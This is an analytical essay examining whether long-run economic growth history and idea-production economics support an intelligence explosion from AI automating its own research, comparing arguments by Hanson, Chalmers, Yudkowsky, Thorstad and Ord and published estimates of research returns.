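Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC, so it has to be estimated. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six sets of long-run population estimates and calls the method behind all of them "educated guess-work". One of Hanson's two figures for the period before 10,000 BC may be badly wrong, because Roodman repeated the calculation behind the estimate of half a million people and got 9.65 million.

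Average growth rates over long periods are more reliable than the individual population estimates. An older estimate that Hanson rejected puts the population at 125,000 in 1 million BC. It implies that population doubled about every 200,000 years until 10,000 BC, close to Hanson's 224,000. But two uncertain estimates spanning nearly two million years cannot show that growth was steady in between, as an exponential mode requires.

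Hanson has only two speed-ups in economic growth to work from, and better data would not add more. They are similar in size, about 250-fold and 140-fold, but that could easily be a coincidence. Hanson argues that a forecast of farming or industry would have seemed just as fantastic to the people living before it. That is a good reason not to dismiss a fast new mode of growth because it sounds absurd, but it is not evidence that one is coming.

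In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, also from June 1998, Hanson put the switch to very fast growth about a century and a half away. He argued that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer. On a mailing list in 2004, Hal Finney wondered how Hanson could reconcile this with his forecast of a sudden new growth mode. The two could be consistent if the new technology supplied its own workers, but the growth record can't establish that it would.

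### The slowdown since the 1960s

In *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, Magnus Vinding (2022) argues that the slowdown in world economic growth undercuts the claim that history gives reason to expect a growth explosion. Growth averaged more than 5% a year in the 1960s and only about 3% in the 2010s, although output had doubled roughly three times since 1960. Vinding calls a fall in the growth rate across three doublings unprecedented in the history of the economy, but considers it only weak evidence against a future explosion.

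Kremer's population figures are rough, but if they are even approximately right, growth has slowed across three doublings before and later recovered. Between about 2200 BC and AD 200, the population doubled three times, from roughly 24 million to 190 million. Growth then averaged 0.02% a year for six centuries, about a third of the rate around 2200 BC. The figures measure people instead of output, but the two moved closely together at the time.

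Economic growth has recently slowed by two percentage points or more. Population growth fell from about 2% a year in the late 1960s to about 1%, which accounts for one of those points. The rest is harder to explain away, because growth in output per person has also slowed in the richest countries. Christiano replies that the last 40 years are just one more trend, and that extending it indefinitely is at least as speculative as expecting the longer acceleration to resume.

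Hanson's preferred formula, like Roodman's curve, fits the slowdown poorly. The formula has the farming and industrial modes contributing equally in 2020, which implies growth halfway between their two rates, or between 5% and 6% a year. The actual trend was about half that. An economy that doubled every 6.3 years would grow by more than 11% a year, which the world economy has never done.

### Why a faster mode is hard to see early

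A new growth mode could already exist without showing up in the statistics. Suppose a sector produces 0.1% of world output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3%.

| Year | Fast sector's share at the start of the year | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| 6 | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| 8 | 9.4% | 12% |
| 10 | 28% | 30% |

World growth often varies by a percentage point or more from one year to the next, so for the first four years nobody could distinguish the fast sector's effect from an ordinary good year. By the sixth year growth is unusually high, and by the tenth it is ten times the old rate. The fast sector doubles every year throughout, so total growth rises only because that sector makes up a larger share of the total.

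Watching the sector instead of the total produces false alarms. Hanson notes that many parts of an economy grow much faster than the whole, and that they almost always slow down as they run into the limits of the economy around them. In hindsight, he thinks the number of scientific journals was a possible early sign of industry. It doubled every 15 years from about 1750, when the whole economy took around a century to double. But an observer in 1750 would have had little reason to choose journals over anything else growing quickly.

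Rapid technical improvement is not enough to create such a sector either. Computer hardware has doubled in performance every year or two for decades, but its share of output has not grown at that rate, because prices fell as performance rose. To judge whether a new sector might change the whole economy's growth, we have to measure the value of its output and ask whether anything will slow it down before it becomes a large part of the total.

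### How much weight the history can carry

The historical record gives a rough starting probability, but the estimate depends on whether we count by doublings of output or by years. Hanson's figures contain two transitions in about 26 doublings, or one in 13. If growth continues at 3% a year, output will double about four times in a century, which gives roughly a 30% chance of a new growth mode. If we count by years instead, two transitions in the 12,000 years since 10,000 BC give a chance of less than 2% a century. Doublings are the better unit if a larger economy produces more attempts to find new ways to grow, as Hanson and Kremer both suppose, but two transitions are too few to confirm that.

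Either figure is the chance that a new mode will appear from any cause. The chance that a particular new technology will cause one is much lower, since thousands of important inventions, including printing and the telephone, did not. The history is therefore good evidence against the claim that growth far above 3% is impossible because it has not happened in living memory. It is a poor basis for predicting when a new mode will begin, and it cannot replace evidence about the technology itself. Kremer's loop suggests what evidence to look for, because growth accelerated while each gain in output supported more people to find the next idea, and stopped accelerating when the link between output and population weakened.

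## Deciding whether gains in intelligence produce further gains

The loop that people expect from AI, in which better machines design still better ones, resembles Kremer's, with engineering in place of births. The gains compound only if each one adds enough to the machines' ability to produce the next.

### Good's argument and the step it left out

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

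But each machine in a series can be better than its maker while the total improvement stays small. If one generation improves by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5% and so on, the whole series gains only about 21%. Good's premises are compatible with both this series and one with steady gains of 10%, which would reach a hundredfold improvement in 49 generations.

A philosopher of mind later made the missing assumption explicit. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, starts from the first system more intelligent than any human, and his argument has roughly three steps:

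1. This system exceeds its maker's intelligence by some amount, δ.
2. Any system that exceeds its maker by at least δ can build a successor that exceeds it by at least δ.
3. Enough steps of δ lead to superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as intelligence at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The argument depends mainly on step 2. Chalmers bases this step on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold until AI reaches superintelligence. If that means a hundredfold improvement and each generation gains 10%, the thesis has to hold 49 times.

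Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that a series of ever smaller increases approaches a limit. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers answered that his steps cannot shrink below δ, because he defined each of them as at least that large. This definition answers the objection, but the argument then depends entirely on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers agreed that the thesis was the key issue, and regretted that none of his 26 commentators had concentrated on it.

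### Are better minds proportionately better designers?

Chalmers's main evidence for the thesis is Alan Turing. He argues that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, but that Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. A 10% gain in ability might therefore produce a gain of much more than 10% in the next generation.

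Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. High returns then are no evidence that returns will stay high through dozens of rounds of improvement. Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of conflating intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer.

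Chalmers avoids the second complaint by basing the argument on any ability that improves the ability to create more of itself, such as programming skill, rather than on general intelligence. This version needs an extra premise linking that ability to others. AI programmers might write still better AI programmers that are no better at curing diseases or running a government, so an explosion in programming skill would matter only to the extent that it improved other abilities.

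A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a good test of the argument's form. If a teacher better than any existing one could train still better teachers, and they could do the same, there should be a "teaching explosion". People have been teaching teachers for thousands of years without one. Chalmers suspects that the human brain limits how much better each class of pupils can become, and that machines need not share that limit. He may be right, but the parody shows that an activity can be applied to itself, and be worth doing, without its gains compounding.

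### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the problem as one of investment. A mind that works on improving minds gains some ability, which it can use to make further improvements. He calls this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment and illustrates it with the first artificial nuclear reactor.

In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago assembled a pile of uranium and graphite in which each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation. If that number had been below 1, the reaction would have died away. At 1.0006 it doubled every two minutes, and Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes. The growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the pile had reached 1.0006 with only the neutrons released immediately, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.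 So even a tiny gain per generation can compound, and the length of a generation determines whether people have time to react.

Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI. In the "fizzle", returns are logarithmic: a system that puts in 1,000 units of work gets back about 7, and reinvesting those 7 raises the next return by 0.1%. In the "combustion", AI gradually adds to the growth of the whole economy. In the "explosion", one system quickly reinvests its gains, by rewriting its software or acquiring more computers, and leaves everyone else behind.

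He takes the explosion seriously because people have never been able to turn the large gains from farming, science and computers into bigger brains or faster neurons. The growth people achieved with fixed brains may therefore be a poor guide to what minds that can improve themselves would do.

Yudkowsky's evidence is mixed. Exponentially more computing power gives a chess program only a steady rise in Elo points. But evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become drastically harder to produce. Yudkowsky admits that this summary is extremely oversimplified, and elapsed time is a crude measure of how much selection took place. He concludes that no single growth law covers all the cases, and that picking the case that resembles one's own view of AI proves nothing. He wants a causal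 model that treats the returns to hardware, speed and better algorithms separately.

### Where Hanson and Vinding think ability comes from

Hanson doubts that intelligence is a single thing a machine could improve. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he described it as a large collection of tools, most useful for only some kinds of problem. He expects progress to come mainly from many small improvements, as with Engelbart's tools. Locomotives improved this way, and similarly, the most famous academic papers in every field receive a fairly small share of its citations. On this view, a machine that perfected one of its tools would be only slightly better at improving the rest.

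General-purpose language models are evidence against the strongest version of this view, because one training method has produced systems that translate, write programs and do mathematics. The claim about small improvements has held up better, since each new model combines many separate changes to its data, training and hardware. But small improvements can also compound. Yudkowsky notes that in Hanson's own equations for an economy where computers can do skilled human work, output doubles within months. Hanson's objection is therefore more about where the feedback happens, and how much of it any one machine can capture, than about whether it exists.

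In his 2022 essay on two models of intelligence and growth, Vinding broadens the objection. He treats individual cognitive ability as only one of many things that growth requires, alongside tools, institutions, materials and energy. On this view, improving one while the others stay fixed achieves less and less.

When only thinking increases, the gain in output depends on how well thinking can substitute for the other inputs. If output grows with the square root of thinking, a hundred times as much thinking gives ten times the output. If every unit of output needs a fixed amount of each input, extra thinking soon stops raising output. Software research is probably closer to the first case, and building a chip factory closer to the second. AI could eventually help supply the other inputs too, but only as fast as people or machines can dig mines and put up buildings.

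Hanson has also argued that superintelligence needs no special explanation, because a civilisation whose abilities keep growing as ours have will reach it within a few centuries. Chalmers answered that the ordinary trends are too slow. Average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, which would add 90 points in 300 years, a large gain but far less than the difference between a mouse and a human. Both men expected far more capable minds eventually, but they disagreed about the rate of progress.

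### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad disputes the claim that machine intelligence would grow at an accelerating rate until machines were many times more intelligent than people. He regards this as an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and gives several reasons to think the growth would slow before machines reached that level.

The most important reason to doubt that gains in intelligence produce further gains is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The research needed to keep Moore's law going in chips rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the problems themselves are hard, no matter who works on them.

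The chip figures can also support the case for compounding. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold over those 43 years. If the researchers had been programs whose number grew in line with the chips they ran on, the supply of research would have risen far faster than the need for it. Yudkowsky adds that it would be an odd coincidence if chips suddenly became much harder to improve just as machines took over the work. But research also needs factories and experiments, which don't multiply when chips improve. Diminishing returns alone don't refute compounding, because the outcome depends on whether problems get harder faster than the ability to solve them grows.

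Thorstad's next reason is bottlenecks. A research cycle might take 100 days, with 90 spent on thinking and programming and 10 on waiting for a result that nobody can speed up. Making the thinking and programming ten times as fast would shorten the cycle to 19 days, and making them a thousand times as fast would shorten it only to a little over 10. Because the 10-day wait remains, the cycle can never run more than ten times as fast.

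A bottleneck of this kind limits the speed of the loop without stopping it, because each cycle may still produce a better system. The arithmetic therefore doesn't support Thorstad's conclusion that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky also points out that uranium bricks don't try to push out a rod that is slowing them down, whereas an intelligent system would look for a way around the obstacle. It might simulate an experiment instead of running it, though the simulation's accuracy would be limited by the data behind it.

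He also argues that intelligence rises more slowly than the computing behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, 33 million times as many, and few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. He cites research in which exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains at chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting. Some of that contrast comes from the choice of scale, as with Elo points. Still, anyone who measures intelligence by chip performance has to explain what "33 million times as intelligent" would mean.

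Thorstad's strongest point may be that exponential growth can take a long time. Growth of 2% a year takes almost 350 years to multiply anything by a thousand, and even doubling every two years takes 20 years. He thinks exponential growth is often too slow to count as an explosion. So his argument could hold even if AI doubled in ability every two years for a decade, which would change the world a good deal.

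### Growth as a function of level

Much of this dispute fits into one equation. If A is a system's ability on some chosen measure, then

dA/dt = f(A)

where dA/dt is how fast ability is rising, and f describes how that speed depends on the level already reached. People who expect diminishing returns think f rises slowly as A grows, or eventually falls. Those who expect an explosion think it rises faster than A.

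The four systems in the table start with an ability of 10 and at first gain 1 unit a year, or 10%. They differ only in how f changes as A rises.

| f changes in proportion to | Years to reach 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (constant f) | 10 | 90 | 990 | 9,990 | Linear |
| A | 6.9 | 23 | 46 | 69 | Exponential |
| A log A | 6.1 | 16 | 25 | 32 | Super-exponential, but finite at every date |
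| A² | 5 | 9 | 9.9 | 9.99 | Singular, infinite at year 10 |

If f is constant, better systems are no better at making improvements, so gains don't compound. If f is proportional to A, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast in absolute terms, and the growth rate stays at 10%. If every generation takes the same time, Chalmers's proportionality thesis gives this second row, where gains compound but the growth rate doesn't rise.

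To find out whether growth is singular, add up the time that each small gain takes. A gain of dA takes dA/f(A), so the time needed to go from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If f is proportional to A², each tenfold rise in A takes a tenth as long as the one before, and the infinite series of rises takes ten years in total. If f is proportional to A log A, the tenfold rises take 16 years, then 9, then 7. They keep getting shorter, but their total time grows without limit.

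Economists usually write f as kA^p. In that form, every p above 1 gives singular growth, so the formula cannot represent growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. Ord argues that such growth is a real possibility. For example, if A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as colleagues are added, in proportion to log A, then total progress is proportional to A log A.

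The last row of the table also has defenders. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates the rate of improvement by dividing the effort put into improving a system by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve. In the model that Thorstad examines, effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, which makes f proportional to A². Bostrom took Moore's law as a sign that recalcitrance falls, assuming that roughly constant effort had produced it. But that effort had grown eighteenfold, so Thorstad is right that the evidence suggests recalcitrance rises.

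### What changes when feedback takes time

These equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately contributed to further gains. Real AI systems improve in steps, because developers have to design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and accounting for it changes the conclusions a great deal.

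If f = A² and ability starts at 1, ability in the continuous equation reaches infinity after one year. If the gains instead come once a year, each new level is the old one plus its square. Ability then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. This growth is very fast, but ability would still be finite after a thousand years.

If the generation time is fixed, only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so the total by that date is also finite. Growth therefore can't be singular, however large each step is. The same holds if the generation time can fall, but never below some positive minimum.

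Ord shows that growth is singular only if two conditions hold. Generation times must shrink fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and ability must have no ceiling. If the nth generation takes 1/n of a year, the total time has no limit, so even gigantic steps in ability will not produce a singularity. If it takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, infinitely many generations fit into about 101 years. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are then enough, because their sum has no limit.

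Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. In the series from 1 to 3.3 million, every round takes a year, but the average doubling time within a round falls from a year in the first to about a month in the fifth. It falls because each round multiplies the value by a larger factor than the last, while the rounds get no shorter. An observer who saw only the falling doubling times might wrongly expect the series to reach infinity soon.

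### Solomonoff's doublings, with and without a floor

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave the classic example of a shrinking generation time in 1985. Computers double in speed every two years while human engineers do the work. Once programs running on those computers can replace the engineers, the first doubling still takes two years. The programs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

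2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4

Infinitely many doublings would be complete within four years.

A new generation of chips takes time to manufacture, however fast its designers think. Suppose that no doubling can take less than six months. The first three doublings then take as long as before, and each later one takes six months.

| Year | Speed with human engineers | Solomonoff's example | With a six-month floor |
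|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | Infinite | 16 |
| 6 | 8 | – | 256 |
| 10 | 32 | – | 65,536 |

With the floor, ordinary exponential growth returns after three and a half years, but speed now doubles every six months instead of every two years. By year 10, the computers are about 2,000 times as fast as human engineers would have made them. The second and third columns of speeds are identical until year 3.5, so nobody could tell from the record up to then whether a floor was about to stop the acceleration.

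Solomonoff's example also leaves out the rising difficulty that Thorstad stresses, but it is easy to add. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, and the workers are twice as fast each time, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, and infinitely many still fit into eight years. If each takes twice as much work, every doubling takes two years. If the work grows faster than that, each doubling takes longer than the last. Singular growth therefore occurs in this model unless difficulty rises at least as fast as the workers' speed, or something else sets a minimum time for each doubling.

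Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some loops are short. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) within seconds, but a fixed model that keeps doing this will soon run out of useful changes. Improving the training of the next model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips can take decades. AI may shorten all of these times, but it probably won't reduce any of them to zero.

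### How an explosion might unfold

If each trip round the loop improves ability by a fixed proportion, and the generation time falls only to some minimum, Ord expects a sequence like this:

1. People do all the research, and ability grows exponentially at the human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the work, which shortens the generation time. The growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
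3. AI does all the work, but the generation time can fall no further. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling, and the whole path turns out to have been an S-curve.

An intelligence explosion could stop well below the limits of intelligence. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may waste most of its computing power. Data could also run out, especially for skills people have never written down. Two explosions that started from different designs might therefore stop at very different levels.

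If Ord's sequence is roughly right, some of the disagreement is about which phase matters. Yudkowsky's argument that faster researchers speed up research describes the second phase, and Thorstad's argument about physical constraints and exhausted ideas describes the fourth. A critic who rejects an intelligence explosion altogether would have to show that growth reaches the fourth phase before ability has risen very far, and an enthusiast would have to give reasons to think the third phase would last.

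### What measurements can and cannot establish

Researchers could measure f by checking whether a more capable AI system speeds up progress by more or less than its gain in ability. Ord warns that such measurements can neither confirm nor exclude an explosion unless one also assumes a form for f, because whether growth is singular depends on how f behaves as ability increases without limit.

A system could start at 10 and grow by exactly 10% a year until it reaches 100, which takes 23 years. If f rises in proportion to A² above 100, where nobody has yet measured it, the system will reach infinity within another ten years. Another system could equally follow the A² row of the table perfectly until it reached 1,000, a few weeks before the predicted infinity, and then gain only a fixed amount each year.

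Something similar has already happened with population. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population to a curve that reached infinity in 2026. The curve matched the record well, but like Kremer's simple formula, it failed once families began to have fewer children, a change that no measurement of the earlier curve could have revealed.

Thorstad objects to Turing that one early observation cannot show what happens later. The same objection applies to Thorstad's own evidence. Falling research productivity in drugs and chips shows how f behaved over the range that human researchers have explored, in fields where the researchers were not improving. It makes continued diminishing returns more likely, but it cannot show that returns will keep falling at levels nobody has reached.

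Measurement error adds to the difficulty when growth is close to exponential. Suppose a system's ability A increases at a rate f = kA^p, starting at 10% a year. If p is 1.05, growth is singular, meaning that ability would become infinite in a finite time. If p is 0.95, growth is slower than exponential. But after a tenfold rise in ability, the growth rates would be 11.2% and 8.9% a year, and few measures of AI ability are accurate enough to distinguish them.

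Ord still counts a measured p above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. He would also want to know whether p is rising or falling, which would take more than one estimate to determine. He suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for the initial training of a model and for the reinforcement learning that follows it. These times can be measured without an agreed unit of intelligence. A company that recorded how long each cycle's design, training, testing and waiting for hardware took could also see which parts AI had shortened and which had stayed the same.

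## Estimating the returns to AI research

The equation dA/dt = f(A) combines two opposing effects in one function. Better AI adds to the supply of research, which speeds progress up, while the easy ideas run out, which slows it down. To measure the two separately, researchers use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

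### The idea-production equation, term by term

A is the level of technology. For AI software, it could be the amount of useful work a system does with a given amount of computing, so A doubles when the same work needs half the computing. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that converts their effort into units of A.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort and for steps that can't begin until others finish. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and having ten times as many makes it only about four times as fast.

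The exponent β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is clearer in the growth rate, which comes from dividing both sides by A:

(dA/dt) / A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If β is 0, a team of constant size keeps technology growing at a constant rate forever. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate the same team can achieve.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues measured the balance between the two exponents without estimating either separately. When technology grows at a steady rate, L^λ must be rising exactly as fast as A^β, so

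growth rate of A / growth rate of L = λ / β = r

The ratio r, the returns to research effort, is the number of times research output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to measure r, calls calculating this ratio the naive method and recommends it only for rough estimates.

Computer chips show how the method works. The eighteenfold rise in chip research that Thorstad cites is about 4.2 doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times, so r was about 5. Ideas were getting harder to find, but each doubling needed only about 14% more research than the one before. This r can't be compared directly with estimates for AI researchers, because Bloom and his colleagues measured research by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. If only the number of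 people grew, r would be lower.

### When AI supplies the researchers

Better software does not produce more human researchers, but it can produce more AI ones. If A doubles because each copy of an AI system needs half as much computing, the same computers can run twice as many copies. Once AI does all the research, L is therefore proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = kA^(1+λ−β)

where k is a constant. This is the earlier form kA^p with p = 1 + λ − β. The growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r is above 1.

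Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, which makes r 1.2. When A doubles, twice as many AI researchers raise the growth rate by 52%, but new ideas also become harder to find, which cuts it by 29%. The net effect is a rise of 7%. If β were 0.7, r would be 0.86 and the growth rate would fall by 7% with each doubling.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on a task lasting up to a working day. At that rate, the computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's.

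To see how quickly progress might accelerate, Chan and colleagues take λ and β from estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three branches of AI research. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 0.76 times as long. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, the time in which better software has recently been halving the computing needed for training. The time for nine doublings is

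4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

Progress slows down if returns are below 1. In the last column of the table, λ is still 1.40 but β is 1.79, so r is 0.78 and each doubling takes 1.31 times as long as the one before.

| Doublings | Improvement in A | Months if r = 1.39 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.78 |
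|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 8 times | 10.5 | 13.5 | 18 |
| 5 | 32 times | 14 | 22.5 | 41 |
| 7 | 128 times | 16 | 31.5 | 82 |
| 9 | 512 times | 17 | 40.5 | 150 |

Nine doublings take 17 months in one case and more than 12 years in the other. But after the first three doublings, the accelerating path is only three months ahead of the steady one.

The accelerating path cannot continue for long. Its ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more, which sets a minimum time between generations of models unless developers find ways round it. In the formula, A becomes infinite in the nineteenth month. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the equation breaks down at such extremes, and that economists have tested it only on growth of a few per cent a year.

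The 17-month figure also depends on an unusual value of λ. Duplicated effort should make λ less than 1, but here it is 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ affects how quickly. If λ were 0.6 and β were lowered to keep r at 1.39, each doubling would take 0.89 times as long as the last. A tenfold acceleration would then need 20 doublings instead of nine and take about three years.

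Progress that eventually fades can still be fast at first. In one example from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, with the current yearly improvement of the best AI systems from better software and more hardware combined.

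### Published estimates of r

Most estimates for AI come from narrow fields with long records. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They measured how much less computing it needed to play at a given strength, which avoids the problem that Elo ratings are logarithmic. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each branch of AI. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from an estimate for computer vision, the recognition of images by computers, and adjusts it for the changes its authors expect after AI takes over the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares these estimates with one of its own.

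| Source | Data | Method | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess program | Statistical fit to the equation | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought | Several kinds of software | Growth of efficiency against growth of research, adjusted by judgement | None | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with fixed hardware |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | Earlier estimate, adjusted by judgement | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
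| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Statistical fit, using numbers of authors | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Statistical fit, using numbers of authors | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | Growth of efficiency against growth of staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. The figures also measure slightly different things. Davidson and Houlden multiply λ/β by the share of research that comes from thinking rather than computing, which they estimate at one half. Without that reduction, their estimate of 1.2 would be 2.4.

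### Why the ranges are so wide

The first difficulty is deciding whose work to count. Bloom and his colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because the research behind it ranged from electric generators to LEDs. AI has the same problem. Tadepalli reports that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year, while research and engineering staff across the sector has grown by about 23% a year. He estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of that growth factor by the logarithm of the staff growth factor gives an r of about 1.1 with OpenAI's figure and 4.4 with the sector's. OpenAI's figure leaves out academic research that the companies use, and the sector's includes many people who contribute little to the leading models.

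Estimates of efficiency growth differ even more. Tadepalli uses four, ranging from 9% a year to more than threefold a year. The lowest comes from an analysis that separated improvements that help at any scale from those that help mainly when computing power is plentiful. The analysis accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale.

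Computing power and research effort grew together in the past. If some of the gains credited to researchers came from bigger computers, r would be lower once the supply of computers stopped growing. Chan and colleagues list this possibility among the reasons that existing estimates may be too high. They say the estimates may also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better tools and instructions.

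The statistics themselves are weak. Erdil and colleagues point out that a useful measure of research effort should at least predict progress better than the assumption that effort has no effect. Often none of the available measures passes this test. A few sudden jumps in the record, like the one in 2020 when Stockfish's developers added a neural network, can also dominate an estimate.

Analysts who try to correct for these problems have to rely on judgement. Davidson and Houlden show each of their adjustments:

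| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Statistical estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and better tools add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new scales of hardware with fresh easy ideas | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

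The final estimate is close to the first one only because large corrections in opposite directions nearly cancel out. The doubling for capability is based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Without this doubling, every later figure would be half as large, and the final r would be 0.6.

Even if Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 for r is right, it implies very little acceleration. With their central values for the other parameters, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, and a tenfold acceleration would need 66 doublings. They expect r to fall as software improves, so progress would start slowing long before that. Most of the speed in their central case comes from a jump at the start, when AI takes over the research and makes software progress about eight times as fast.

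Allowing for uncertainty in all these numbers, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact figures.

### Can thinking replace computing power?

AI researchers need computing power for the experiments that test their ideas. A company with a million AI researchers and no more computers than before might have many more good ideas than it could test. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) allow for this by replacing L in the equation with a combination of research labour and computing power.

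The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. When σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of computers, perhaps because researchers choose their experiments better. When σ is below 1, extra thinking eventually achieves almost nothing without more computing. In terms of r and β, Whitfill and Wu's conditions for explosive growth with fixed hardware are:

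| Value of σ | Condition |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r multiplied by labour's share of research is above 1 |
| Below 1 | β is below 0, so ideas get easier to find |

The middle condition is hard to meet. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research, which is the share of spending Tadepalli gives, r must be above 3, and none of the central estimates in the earlier table is that high. Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, because if ideas got easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers would be enough to cause an explosion.

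To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the companies responded by greatly increasing computing power per employee, they were probably substituting computing for labour. The main estimate of σ is 2.58, so labour and computing look like good substitutes.

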